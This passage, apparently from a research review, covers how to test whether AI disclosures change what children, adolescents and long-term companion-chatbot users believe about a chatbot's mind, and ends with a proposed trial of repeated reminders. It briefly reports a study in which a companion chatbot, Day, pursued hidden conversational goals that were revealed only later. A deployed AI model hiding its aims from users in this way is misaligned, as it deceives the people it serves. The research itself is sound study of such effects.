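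The flattery experiment needs a similar distinction, between participants who had behaved well and those who hadn't. Some probably had, and they were right to go on thinking so after the warning. An average over both groups can't show whether the warning helped those who needed it. Researchers could have independent judges read each participant's account of the conflict, without the chatbot's replies, and check whether the warning had more effect on people the judges thought were in the wrong. The accounts would be one-sided, so the judges would sometimes judge participants too favorably.

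Some decisions, such as whether to confide in a chatbot or pay for it, can't be judged by an outside standard, but the researcher can ask the users. At the end of the study, the researcher would fully explain to everyone how the chatbot worked and what its operator wanted, then let them delete what they had confided, take back their money or revise their opinion. If users who saw the disclosure change their decisions less often than users who didn't, the disclosure probably told them much of what they needed to know. Some people will stand by a decision out of pride, so reversing it should be private and easy.

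## Testing children

Researchers designed most of the methods above for adults, who can use a rating scale and mostly decided long ago which kinds of things have minds. Children are still working this out, using theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and feelings to others and to see that these can differ from one's own. A capacity disclosure makes an extra demand on that ability. If a chatbot tells a child that it missed her, and later that it has no feelings, she has to understand that something can say it has a feeling without having one.

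### What children believe about machines at different ages

Babies treat some machines as social long before they can answer questions about them. *Honest machines?* (Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze, 2024) reviews experiments in which 10-month-olds expected people to talk to an interactive humanoid robot. In one reviewed experiment with older children, three-year-olds did no better than chance at saying whether robots, animals and objects were alive. Five-year-olds were right about animals and objects but still at chance about a humanoid robot. The tendency to see robots as living or feeling then declines slowly. In another experiment, 9- and 12-year-olds were more inclined than 15-year-olds to treat a humanoid robot as having a mind and moral standing.

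Trust in machines as sources of fact seems to grow over the same years. Children aged 7 and 8 have a stronger preference for asking a voice assistant for facts than children aged 4 and 5, though they would rather get personal information from a human. A disclosure about feelings may therefore correct the most misconceptions at around age five, while one about mistakes may be more useful at around age ten. Hoehl and colleagues caution that these studies compare different children, so the older ones may differ partly because they grew up with different technology.

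Many children also hold beliefs about robots that adults might consider incompatible. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues had 22 children aged 3 to 7 play with Tega, a fluffy robot. Afterwards, 84% said a person had made the robot, 74% said it could think, and all of them said it could be happy. Telling such children that engineers built the robot would repeat what they already know, and they see no conflict between that and its being happy.

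Similar mixtures appear with AI that has no body. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, told 37 children aged 6 to 10 about a "SmartBot" and showed them a generative AI writing a story and making a picture on request. Ninety-five percent understood that the SmartBot was not alive, but they disagreed about whether it had feelings or made its own decisions. According to Langer and colleagues, earlier research found the same with Amazon's Alexa, which children may credit with thinking, feeling and knowing while understanding that it isn't alive. (The children also tried to tell the AI's texts and pictures from a human teacher's. They were right 49% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so they can't be expected to work out for themselves when they need an identity disclosure.)

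Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of children using chatbots based on language models. One of the five patterns they identify is a "dual consciousness" about the chatbot, which they link to cognitive dissonance. Another is that children explain breakdowns in the conversation with human stories. This second pattern is hard to reconcile with a theory they also describe, that an AI's unexpected failures push users towards a more accurate picture of it. For example, a child who thinks the chatbot gave a silly answer because it was tired does not come away with a more accurate picture.

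The target belief therefore has to suit both the child's age and the product. "It is not alive" would be a reasonable target for a humanoid robot but nearly useless for the SmartBot, because of the ceiling effect.

### Questions a child can answer

Young children may say yes to whatever an adult asks, and if all the questions are like "Does it have feelings?", researchers would mistake this for belief. Langer and colleagues asked the children the same eight yes-or-no questions about the SmartBot and about the human teacher. The answers about the teacher help show which children misunderstood a question or said yes to everything. The researchers then averaged the answers into scores for "experience" and "agency". These averages are less helpful for testing a disclosure, because the agency score includes a question about reliability, whether the SmartBot always gives correct information.

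The youngest children may only be able to answer yes or no. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) used the Attribution of Mental States questionnaire, an interview of 25 yes-or-no questions that researchers have used with children aged 3 to 9. The child sees a picture of the robot or chatbot she is being asked about, which should help keep her from answering about robots in general. A yes still needs interpreting. Most of the children who met the robot Tega said that it could grow, but one explained that people could build a robot bigger.

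Older children can use rating scales if someone teaches them how. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, started by asking each child how much they liked candy, dog food and carrots, on a picture scale from "not at all" to "a lot". These practice items should produce answers across the scale, so a child who gives all three the same rating may need the scale explained again. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, used five bars of increasing height. They avoided smiley faces and colours, which might suggest that some answers are better than others.

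The IDAQ, a questionnaire that measures anthropomorphism as a general trait, has a child form. Van Straten and colleagues reworded its four technology questions to be about one robot, such as "Nao can think for itself", so that they measured beliefs a disclosure could reasonably change.

**Comparisons and forced choices.** *A child-robot theater afterschool program* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared children's views of robots, babies and beetles. A beetle is alive but can't plan much, so a child who rates a robot above a beetle for planning but below it for pain is making distinctions, not simply liking robots. After nine weeks of lessons and play with robots, the 21 children had a more realistic view of robots' bodily sensations and ability to act on their own. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. Forced choices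 are even simpler, but researchers have to account for guessing, because a child who guesses between two options will pick each one half the time.

**Whom children trust to teach them.** Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi showed children pictures of identical-looking robots, one described as having a mind, one a heart and one a body. Two robots then gave an unfamiliar object different names, "modi" and "toma", and the child said what she thought it was called. This is harder to answer by repeating a description, since nobody has told her which robot is right. From about age seven and a half, children chose the name given by the robot with a mind over the name given by the robot with a heart at least 63% of the time. Other children chose which of these two robots to copy when giving toys or stickers to poorer children, and their choices did not differ from chance at any age.

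**Behaviour.** Caruana, Moffat and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptions of intelligence & sentience shape children's interactions with robot reading companions*, let 29 children choose one of three robots and then read a book to it. Only three children chose the animal-like robot, though the children had rated all the robots about equally friendly. A real choice can reveal preferences that a rating misses. After watching short videos of the robots moving, 47% of the children had switched their first preference, so a preference based on a still picture may not last.

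Other behaviours are harder to interpret. An experimenter interrupted Tega's turn in a game and said it was time to put the robot away in its box. Most children thought this was fine, but their reasons included that Tega lived in the box and that grown-ups are allowed to stop a turn, so their answer may not mean that they saw Tega as a mere object.

### Checking what children took in

When researchers describe a robot to a child and then ask how much the child likes it, they assume the child understood the description. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi ran the experiment once without checking whether children understood and once with a check, and some of the results changed.

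In the version without checks, 95 children aged 6 to 9 heard about four robots. One could understand things with its mind, one could feel things in its heart, one could feel hunger and pain in its body, and one could do none of this. The first three descriptions ended with a vague remark that the robot was otherwise not like the child, but did not specify what it lacked, so a child could assume that a robot that felt love could also think.

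The repeat study, with 96 children, made this explicit. After each description, the experimenter also asked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot could feel things in its heart. The experimenter corrected wrong answers and asked again. The researchers replaced two children who kept getting the same question wrong.

| Average rating from 0 to 3 | Mind | Heart | Body | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
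| Similar to me, no checks | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.91 | 0.39 |
| Similar to me, with checks | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 0.52 |
| Want to learn from it, no checks | 2.25 | 2.07 | 1.86 | 1.27 |
| Want to learn from it, with checks | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.99 |

With clearer descriptions and checks, children rated the three robots with mental capacities about half a point less similar to themselves. They also preferred to learn from the robot with a mind rather than the one with a heart, a preference that had not been clear before. A researcher with only the earlier data might have concluded that children don't care whether a teacher can think or feel.

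The comparison can't show how much the checks contributed, because the researchers also changed the wording and recruited partly in different places. They could vary the checks and the wording separately, so that some children heard the vague description with checks and others heard the clear one without them.

Correcting children's mistakes during a check also teaches them, as teach-back does. This suits a study of how children respond to robots with different minds, where every child has to start from the same description. In a test of a disclosure, researchers should save the corrections until the end and keep children who failed the check in the analysis. The naming task returned to the vague descriptions and had no checks, so some of what looked like guessing among the youngest children may have been confusion about which robot was which.

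### Fourteen remarks about a robot

Van Straten and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on a capacity disclosure to children. They analysed data from 144 Dutch schoolchildren aged 8 and 9, half of whom heard the disclosure. They excluded nine others who had taken a philosophy course on social robots the week before. Each child spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a humanoid robot about 57 cm tall, which chatted, acted out sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An assistant in the room controlled the robot, which said exactly the same things to every child.

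An experimenter sat with the child and the Nao robot and made 14 scripted remarks. In the disclosure group, the remarks were about Nao's lack of intelligence, self-consciousness, emotion, an identity of its own, and awareness of other people. When Nao asked for the child's favourite colour, for example, the experimenter said that robots have no favourite things because machines don't like or dislike anything. In the control group, the experimenter instead said that there are many more colours than the child could think of. The two scripts were 512 and 514 words long, and matching passages differed by no more than five characters, so both groups got the same number of interruptions and about the same amount of adult attention.

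The disclosure also included demonstrations. The experimenter invited the child to answer "pizza" to a question about food, and Nao couldn't respond properly because its computer held only sentences about fries and pancakes. Later the experimenter turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it kept talking. Unlike people who read a written notice in an app, these children saw the limits for themselves, with an adult there to explain them. That may be why they didn't make up stories about a tired or absent-minded robot to explain the failures.

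A different assistant then asked the questions. Van Straten and colleagues report each result as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that the disclosure explains:

partial η² = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups)

Partial eta squared runs from 0, when the groups have the same average, to 1, when the groups differ but everyone within each group gives the same answer. The word "partial" matters only in experiments that vary several things at once. For two groups of equal size, partial eta squared is close to d² / (d² + 4), so a d of 0.2 corresponds to 0.01 and a d of 0.8 to 0.14.

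| What the children were rating | Control | Disclosure | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether they heard the unrelated remarks | 4.69 | 1.84 | 0.82 |
| Whether they heard the remarks about Nao | 2.25 | 4.68 | 0.76 |
| Anthropomorphism, closely worded scale | 3.53 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| Anthropomorphism, adapted from Godspeed | 3.53 | 2.22 | 0.54 |
| Whether Nao is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 | 0.32 |
| Similarity to themselves | 2.74 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
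| Human or machine (9 = machine) | 5.03 | 6.00 | 0.08 |
| Trust | 4.33 | 3.89 | 0.08 |
| Feeling of being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 | 0.03 |
| Closeness | 3.89 | 3.75 | 0.01 |

The ratings run from 1 to 5, except the human-or-machine judgment, which runs from 1 to 9. Every difference is statistically significant except the one for closeness.

### Repeating the lesson or understanding it

The effects are smaller for questions less similar to what the experimenter said. The scale worded most like the experimenter's statements asked whether Nao could think for itself, choose what it did, and be happy and angry. The experimenter had told the disclosure group that Nao couldn't think for itself, choose what to do, or be happy or sad. A child could get nearly the lowest score by repeating what the experimenter said, whether or not she believed it.

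Van Straten and colleagues foresaw this and included the Godspeed scale as a check, but it is only a partial one. One of its four items was "Nao is like a machine", and the experimenter had told the children more than once that Nao was a machine. The item about being a kind of person is less close to what the experimenter said.

The ratings of whether Nao was alive are better evidence of understanding. None of the 14 remarks mentioned being alive or dying, yet the disclosure lowered these ratings by more than one point out of five (d of about 1.35). The children seem to have drawn their own conclusion from what they heard and saw. They could still have guessed what answers the adults wanted, because an eight-year-old can tell what 14 remarks about what a robot can't do are meant to teach.

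For the human-or-machine judgment, children placed Nao on a nine-point line between a picture of a man and woman and a picture of a laptop. Those who had heard the disclosure averaged 6, nearer the middle than the laptop. This looks like the most damaging result for the disclosure, but some children may have been comparing appearances, since a dancing robot with a head, arms and legs looks more like a person than a laptop does. A single question is also noisier than a scale of several. A fairer version might replace the laptop with a toy robot or a talking doll.

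Another reason trust and closeness are further from the disclosure's wording is that they aren't beliefs about Nao's mind. A child can feel close to a stuffed rabbit without thinking that it has feelings. If a child still feels close to Nao after an accurate disclosure, that doesn't show that the child failed to understand it.

Lower trust is hard to interpret too. The children may have thought Nao was less kind or honest in general, or, as van Straten and colleagues suggest, they may have felt that Nao had kept quiet about things the experimenter then had to reveal. One of the trust questions was whether Nao could keep a secret. An assistant was operating the robot, so a child who came to doubt this more was becoming more accurate. Trust scores varied much more in the disclosure group (a standard deviation of 0.94 against 0.53), which suggests that some children lost a good deal of trust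 and others little or none.

The study doesn't rule out an effect on closeness. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.38 points, about half a standard deviation, to a rise of 0.10. With 72 children per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.47 and would often have missed smaller ones.

Transfer questions could separate repetition from understanding more cleanly:

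- Would Nao be frightened if somebody switched off the lights? The script mentioned happiness, sadness and worry, but not fear of the dark.
- Could Nao tell the same story again tomorrow? The right answer is yes, because the story is in its computer, and a child who has simply learned to say no about Nao will get this wrong.
- If you tell Nao that your favourite food is soup, what will happen? The researcher can let the child predict and then try it.

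A researcher could also ask the child to explain Nao to a younger child, and repeat some of the questions a month later. The script would need rewriting for a generative chatbot. Children heard that a robot can say only what is already in its computer and can't react to whatever comes into their minds. That was true of Nao in this experiment, but a child who has used ChatGPT would quickly see that it is false of a chatbot.

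### Why earlier explanations seemed to fail

Before 2020, the evidence suggested that explaining robots to children made little difference. Van Straten and colleagues describe a study by Turkle and colleagues in which children kept their feelings of companionship after learning how a robot worked and controlling it themselves. In another study, by Bumby and Dautenhahn, children attributed feelings and free will to a robot after watching someone program it.

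Kory Westlund and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with a robot called Tega. An adult introduced the robot to some children as a "new friend" (the friend group) and to others as "the robot", referring to it as "it" (the machine group). The children's answers about the robot's mind did not differ between the groups. The groups did differ in how much they looked at the robot, but not in a consistent direction. The machine group looked at it more while child and robot examined pictures together (46% of the time against 34%), and the friend group looked at it more during one of the robot's turns in a game (49% against 20%). More than half of the parents in the friend group remarked, unprompted, that their child was less shy or more talkative than usual, and none in the machine group did.

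With about 11 children per group, that experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if d was at least 1.2. The null result on the questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that the introduction made no difference. The machine introduction also contained no denials, and calling Tega "it" does not tell a five-year-old that the robot can't be sad.

Van Straten and colleagues think the main problem with all three earlier studies was that children were told that a robot was a machine and how it worked, which they can accept while still believing that it thinks and feels. The 2020 disclosure addressed thinking and feeling directly. The earlier studies also used coarser measures of belief, such as group discussion or yes-or-no questions, which can miss a child who has become less sure. The main explanation is plausible, and it fits the children who said that a person had made Tega and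 that it could be happy. But the 2020 experiment also used older children than the Tega study, many more of them, and 14 remarks instead of a brief introduction. Researchers could test the explanation by giving one group of children 14 remarks about motors and wires and a second group 14 remarks about thoughts and feelings.

### When the robot describes itself

Van Straten and colleagues had the experimenter, rather than the robot Nao, make the disclosure for two reasons. Children were more likely to believe an adult. Also, if Nao explained its own limits, for example by saying "I don't know that I exist", it would seem to know something about itself, and so to have the self-consciousness that the disclosure denies.

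A statement can be true without coming from self-knowledge. When a recorded voice in a lift announces that the lift is out of order, nobody supposes that the lift has examined itself. Kim's argument about denials of consciousness leaves room for the same explanation, because a denial may be true even if it isn't an introspective report. This distinction is harder for eight-year-olds than for philosophers, so studies need to test whether children take a robot's denial as a recorded message or as the robot's report about itself.

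*The wizard and I* (2022) reports an experiment in which 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a Nao robot. The experiment independently varied whether children could see that a person was controlling the robot and whether the robot described itself. Seeing the operator made children rate the robot as less autonomous and less human. The robot's self-description made children see it as less similar to themselves, although there was reason to fear it would make the robot seem more human. Neither feature changed how alive the robot seemed, how close children felt to it, or how much they trusted it. Each comparison had about 84 children per group, so the experiment could have missed moderate effects on these outcomes.

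In *Transparent robots* (2023), a robot told some of the 276 children, aged 8 to 10, that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Those who heard this felt less close to the robot and trusted it less than those who did not. If children noticed the contradiction in a robot explaining that it lacked such capacities, the contradiction did not stop the disclosure from having an effect.

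Closeness fell significantly in the 2023 experiment, where the robot made the disclosure, but not in the 2020 experiment, where the experimenter made it. This doesn't show that a disclosure reduces closeness only when it comes from the robot, because both experiments may have found the same modest effect, which only the larger 2023 one could detect. If the 2023 groups were about equal in size, an effect of around 0.24 standard deviations would have been significant, while the 2020 results are compatible with a fall of up to 0.5. Neither experiment compared speakers. A comparison would need the same words from the robot, from an adult and perhaps from a recording of the person who built the robot.

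In the 2023 study, children who heard the disclosure also anthropomorphised the robot less, which statistically accounted for some of the fall in closeness and trust. They also saw the robot as less similar to themselves, which helped account for the fall in closeness only. This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because the researchers randomised the disclosure but not how human each child found the robot. A child who had come to like the robot less for some other reason might therefore rate it as less human.

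The simplest way to learn how children interpret a robot's account of itself is to ask them, "How does Nao know that it can't think?" A child who answers that somebody put the sentence in its computer has understood, but one who answers that Nao worked it out has accepted the statement while still treating Nao as something that thinks. The closely worded scale would also need changing for a robot that describes itself. It includes the item "Nao knows that Nao is a robot" and counts agreement as anthropomorphism, although a child who has just heard the robot call itself a machine has some reason to agree.

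People disagree about whether a fall in closeness is good. Some ethicists worry that friendships with robots are deceptive, while others argue that a child may need to bond with a robot to benefit from it. *The next best friend?* (2021), a doctoral thesis that includes three experiments on children and robots, concludes that openness about a robot's nature can change how children see it without preventing a relationship. Researchers who have written down the belief they want children to hold can judge the disclosure against it, and report closeness separately so that readers can decide whether the change is good.

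### Chatbots that state their limits to adolescents

Teenagers are less likely than young children to think that a machine is alive, but many use chatbots that talk like friends. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) compared that style with a plainer one by showing 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two short written conversations. In both, a student complained that classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot wrote that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it stated that AI doesn't experience feelings, avoided "I", and gave advice in general terms, such as by saying what many students find. Each participant and a parent read both conversations in random order.

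| Adolescents' average rating (1–5) | Friend style | Plain style with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Of the 253 adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the friend style and 14% the plain one. Among parents, 53% preferred the friend style for their child and 29% the plain one. (Another 27 adolescents wanted to talk to neither chatbot, and the percentages leave them out.)

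Kim and colleagues conclude that the plain style reduced human-likeness, trust and closeness while seeming about as helpful, but the conclusion about helpfulness is doubtful. The difference in helpfulness was not significant (p = 0.08), yet the raw gap of 0.41 points was larger than the significant gap of 0.31 for trust. The statistical models adjusted for different characteristics of the adolescents, which can produce this kind of reversal. Adolescents may well have found the plain chatbot somewhat less helpful, so a company should not assume that this disclosure leaves perceived helpfulness unchanged.

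The experiment also cannot show what effect the statement about feelings had. It was one clause in a 179-word conversation, and the rest of the conversation also differed between the two chatbots. The friend-style chatbot said it was proud of the student and promised to have their back, while the other cited research on teamwork. The sentence that denied the chatbot feelings also said that AI "knows" how upsetting it is to be ignored, which attributes a different mental capacity to it. The human-likeness scale was a version of Godspeed's and had the same weakness as a measure of belief in a mind.

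Adolescents who preferred the friend style had higher anxiety scores than those who preferred the plain style (an average of 51, compared with 45), and their parents rated the quality of their family relationships lower (47, compared with 52). Both scales have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the plain style, and the differences don't show that loneliness or worry caused anyone's choice. But if anxious teenagers are the most likely to mistake a chatbot's warmth for care, and they can choose among many chatbots, they may leave the one that keeps reminding them of its limits. An experiment that assigns everyone a chatbot to read about would not detect this.

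A better test would separate the effect of the disclosure from the effect of the chatbot's tone. Researchers could write a warm conversation and a plain one, each with and without the sentence "I'm a computer program, so I don't have feelings", and show each adolescent one of the four versions. They could then ask what the chatbot would feel if the student never came back, and whether it would tell anyone what the student had written. If the disclosure corrected the answers as well in the warm conversation as in the plain one, a company could keep the friendly tone that adolescents prefer without making the disclosure less effective. To detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations within each tone, the study would need about 175 adolescents per version, or 700 in all. It would need more to show that the disclosure worked better in one tone than in the other.

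## Testing people who use companion chatbots for months

Nearly all the experiments described so far tested people with a chatbot or robot they had first encountered that day. Someone who has talked to the same companion every evening for a year has formed her picture of it over hundreds of conversations, so a one-sentence disclosure notice may do less to change it. She has probably seen the notice so often that she no longer reads it. She also chose the companion and can leave if a notice spoils the experience, whereas a paid participant uses whatever chatbot the researcher provides.

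*The User-In-Context Framework* describes a study by Skjuve and colleagues that followed companion users over time and found that they grew more trusting and confided more. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people talk to a chatbot daily for four weeks, some of them about personal topics. A second paper from that trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), reports that emotional support from an AI was better only for people who had chosen it.

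### What long-term users believe

Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 users of Replika and 101 users of ChatGPT. All of them had used the chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. On average, Replika's users rated its sentience, meaning its capacity for good and bad experiences, at about 5.4, while ChatGPT's users rated ChatGPT's at 2.1.

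Replika users' average of 5.4 was probably on a scale from 0 to 10, the range they used for their emotions towards the chatbot. That would put the average user close to the midpoint, but the published standard error implies a standard deviation of about 3.5, so many users were far from it. One chart caption gives the range as 1 to 7, which would put the average well above the middle. That range can't be right for this item, because on a scale from 1 to 7 with an average of 5.4, the standard deviation can't exceed √((5.4 − 1) × (7 − 5.4)), or about 2.7.

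Answers to a separate question support this reading. Just over a quarter of the Replika users thought that some AI is already sentient, compared with 8.9% of the ChatGPT users. Even in a sample recruited partly from online fan groups for each chatbot, most Replika users did not report this belief. The survey can't show that Replika caused the belief. Replika users were more inclined to think that an AI could contain a soul or spirit, and they may have thought so before they installed the app.

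Manoli and colleagues then interviewed 15 users of each chatbot. About half of the Replika users credited it with genuine humanlike qualities. The rest were ambivalent, including a man who described himself as married to his Replika but was "not ready" to believe it had thoughts and emotions. The researchers call this "bounded personhood", a deep attachment to something the user declines to treat as a full person. A ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but still felt that deleting it would be like "killing it".

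Most interviewees said that the conversations felt real while they lasted, and that they concluded otherwise only when they stopped to think. A questionnaire makes people stop to think, so it may underestimate how strongly users believe in a conversation while it is happening, which is when they decide what to confide. Researchers could check this by asking a random half of users one belief question during a chat and asking the other half the same question the next morning.

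Long-term users can also interpret a true statement to fit what they already believe. One woman's Replika had written something so violent that it gave her nightmares. She said that when Replikas write hurtful things, she remembers that "this is not them" and blames programming "they don't control". She knew about the programming and used it to excuse the companion. A reminder that the companion is a computer program might have confirmed her view, and she would still have passed a recall check. A better test would be a transfer question, such as "Your companion became colder after an update. What happened?"

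### Following beliefs over several weeks

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants answered surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. From day 7, the surveys included 22 items on how far they thought the chatbot or game had experiences, agency, consciousness and human likeness.

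Chatting with Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health, loneliness or relationships. But people who had wanted company more on the first day anthropomorphised Replika more, while lonelier people did not. Those who anthropomorphised it more also reported that the chats affected their interactions with family and friends more.

The researchers measured social impact as the distance between each rating and the neutral point of 4, so a user who found Replika fairly harmful (2) and one who found it fairly helpful (6) received the same score. They did not randomise how much of a mind people saw in Replika, so the path from wanting company, through anthropomorphism, to social impact rests only on correlations.

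*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that a follow-up to the trial four weeks later found the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. People assigned to use Replika evidently don't often become the attached users legislators worry about. Although the trial didn't test disclosures, its result means that a study of how they affect attached users has to recruit people who are already attached.

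Researchers usually can't alter the companion chatbots people already use, so Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, looked for a substitute. They surveyed 303 companion users, and 110 of these then talked to a new, plain chatbot called Study Bot once a week for four weeks, rating it after each session. At first they rated Study Bot differently from their own companions, but by the third week the ratings had moved significantly closer to those they gave their companions.

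If that holds up, a researcher could test a disclosure on Study Bot from the third week and learn something about how users would respond to the same disclosure from their own companion. A test in the first week would be too early, because users wouldn't yet have applied their usual beliefs to Study Bot. But the ratings may have converged because people who answer the same questionnaire repeatedly settle into the same answers for everything. A comparison group that had never used a companion would have helped to rule this out. Similar ratings also don't imply similar attachment, since few people would grieve over losing Study Bot.

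Disclosing a chatbot's goals after a month of use can also divide users. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, built a companion called Day, which 22 adults used for a month. Day had a hidden goal in each conversation, such as drawing the user out on a subject, and the researchers revealed these goals in an interview at the end. Some participants felt empowered by the disclosure and others were disenchanted, so an average over the two groups might have shown no effect.

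### The argument against reminders

In February 2026 the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion article on recurring reminders like those New York requires. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that users already know the companion isn't human and that knowing this doesn't stop them becoming attached. They also argue that this knowledge can deepen the attachment by encouraging users to confide, and that being reminded of it can distress them.

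The claim that users already know their chatbot is not human rests on several studies of people in relationships with chatbots. Manoli and colleagues' interviews are consistent with that claim, but about half of the Replika interviewees seemed to think that the chatbot felt something. The wording of the reminder therefore matters a good deal. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo says New York's reminders state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the statute requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, which users already know.

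The evidence that many people become attached to a chatbot despite knowing it is an AI is also observational. It can't establish whether they would have been equally attached without knowing, or whether a well-timed reminder would change the attachment. In the nearest experiment, children felt less close to a robot after it told them that it was a machine without human psychological capacities. The children had just met the robot, so the result is weak evidence about an adult who has had a companion chatbot for two years, but it is a reason not to consider the question settled.

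Campos-Castillo argues that people confide in chatbots partly because they don't expect something that isn't human to judge them or gossip, and that decades of research show that sharing intimate details strengthens attachment. Both claims are plausible, but it is an inference that reminding users the chatbot isn't human would start this process, and that inference is hard to reconcile with the claim that users already know. A reminder gives such users no new reason to confide, so it could work only by bringing the fact to mind while they decide what to type. If that can change what they type, it might also weaken their attachment, and the argument gives no reason to expect one effect more than the other.

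The claim that reminding users a chatbot is artificial can distress them comes from accounts of a "bittersweet paradox", in which people draw comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is artificial. One participant quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) said, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", and explained that they had no one else. Nobody had shown this participant a notice, so the quotation shows only that the thought can hurt. It is reasonable to infer that a notice could provoke the thought, but the size and duration of the effect are unknown. The most serious version of the claim, that a reminder could encourage a user to think of dying in order to join the chatbot, is inferred from the final message of one young person who died by suicide.

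None of the four steps rests on an experiment with reminders, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo are fairly open about this. They call for research on when to send reminders and when to pause them, not for abolishing them. They expect reminders to do less harm in less emotionally intense conversations.

### The case for reminders

Some users are confused about what the chatbot is. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, about half from users themselves and half from other people. Delusions appeared in 55% of the reports, loss of insight (an inability to recognise one's own delusion or illness) in 41%, and a belief that the AI was conscious in 31%. Dohnány and colleagues argue that people may be at greater risk if a mental health condition affects how they test beliefs against reality.

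We can't tell from these reports how common such cases are among all users, because people sent them in when something had gone wrong. The reports also differed by source, with belief in AI consciousness mentioned in 46% of the second-hand ones but only 17% of the first-hand ones. It isn't clear that a notice would help, because a person who has lost insight may read "this is not a human" as part of a cover-up. The case for a notice is stronger for people at an earlier stage, who have begun to wonder and might still welcome a plain answer.

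A better argument for reminders is that they could prompt ordinary users to reflect on what the chatbot is. Manoli and colleagues' interviewees knew what it was whenever they reflected, but lost track of this while they talked to it. A reminder could therefore help even if users already know the information in it.

### How readers react when a chatbot mentions that it is an AI

In the closest recent experiment on companions and AI statements, participants read conversations instead of chatting with a companion themselves. For *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write both sides of 2,240 short conversations. In each, the simulated chatbot showed either one of 15 behaviours, such as claiming a personal history, calling the user "my darling" or making clear that it was an AI, or no special behaviour. In the first study, 628 Americans each read 15 conversations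 and rated the chatbots.

Readers found chatbots that mentioned being an AI less likeable than the plain version and were less willing to rely on them for information and tasks. Ratings of humanlikeness did not change significantly. If companion users responded the same way, a reminder in the companion's own words would make it less likeable without making it seem less human.

That condition is very uncertain. Each behaviour received only about 490 ratings in this study, and the researchers note that they had limited statistical power to compare individual behaviours, so they could have missed a modest effect on humanlikeness. They also excluded from the analysis conversations in which the user asked about the AI itself, where such a statement would be most natural.

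The bigger difficulty is that these people were reading somebody else's conversation. Companionship behaviours such as endearments and claimed emotions made the chatbots less likeable overall, and in a second study of 3,646 people in four countries, they also made the chatbots seem less humanlike. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found the opposite effect on humanlikeness when people chatted with the bots themselves. The person being addressed may enjoy an endearment that embarrasses an onlooker, or be hurt by a disclaimer that an onlooker finds merely stiff.

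### How repeated notices wear out

A New Yorker who opens a companion app every day can see the opening notice 365 times a year. If she chats for half an hour each evening, she will never reach the three-hour reminder, so the only disclosure she gets under the law is the same notice at the start of each chat. No experiment seems to have measured how seeing that notice for the two-hundredth time affects a user.

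A notice can lose its effect because users stop seeing it or because they have learned all they can from it. These causes call for different remedies, and a researcher could tell them apart by waiting until beliefs have stopped changing, then giving a random half of users the same message in new words and a new place on the screen. If their beliefs start changing again, they had stopped seeing the old version. If their beliefs stay the same and a recall check shows that they read the new version, they had probably already learned all they could from the message.

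The harm from repeated disclosures may not fade at the same speed as the benefit. A lonely user might learn everything useful from the first three notices and be saddened by the next sixty. Or the sadness might fade before the notices stop being useful. A one-session experiment can't detect either pattern, and whether permanent reminders are a good policy depends on which one occurs.

### A trial that could test the dispute

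There appears to be no published trial of repeated reminders among companion users as of December 2026. One could run for twelve weeks with adults who already use a companion, and with the cooperation of the company that makes it. Researchers would randomly assign users to one of five groups:

| Group | Message | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | None | Starting point |
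| Neutral | "You have been chatting for a while" | The effect of the interruption |
| Identity | "You are not communicating with a human" | The effect of the familiar fact |
| Capacity | "Most experts think chatbots like this one have no feelings" | The effect of a less familiar fact |
| Delayed identity | The identity message, held back until an emotional conversation is over | The effect of timing |

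Users in the four groups that see a reminder message would be randomly assigned again, to see it either once a day or every half-hour of chatting. The software would also skip a random quarter of the reminders. Researchers could then compare each user's mood and next few lines after a reminder with those after a skipped one, to test whether reminders sadden people or lead them to confide more. New York's law would rule out some of this, so the trial would have to recruit users in places where the law doesn't require reminders.

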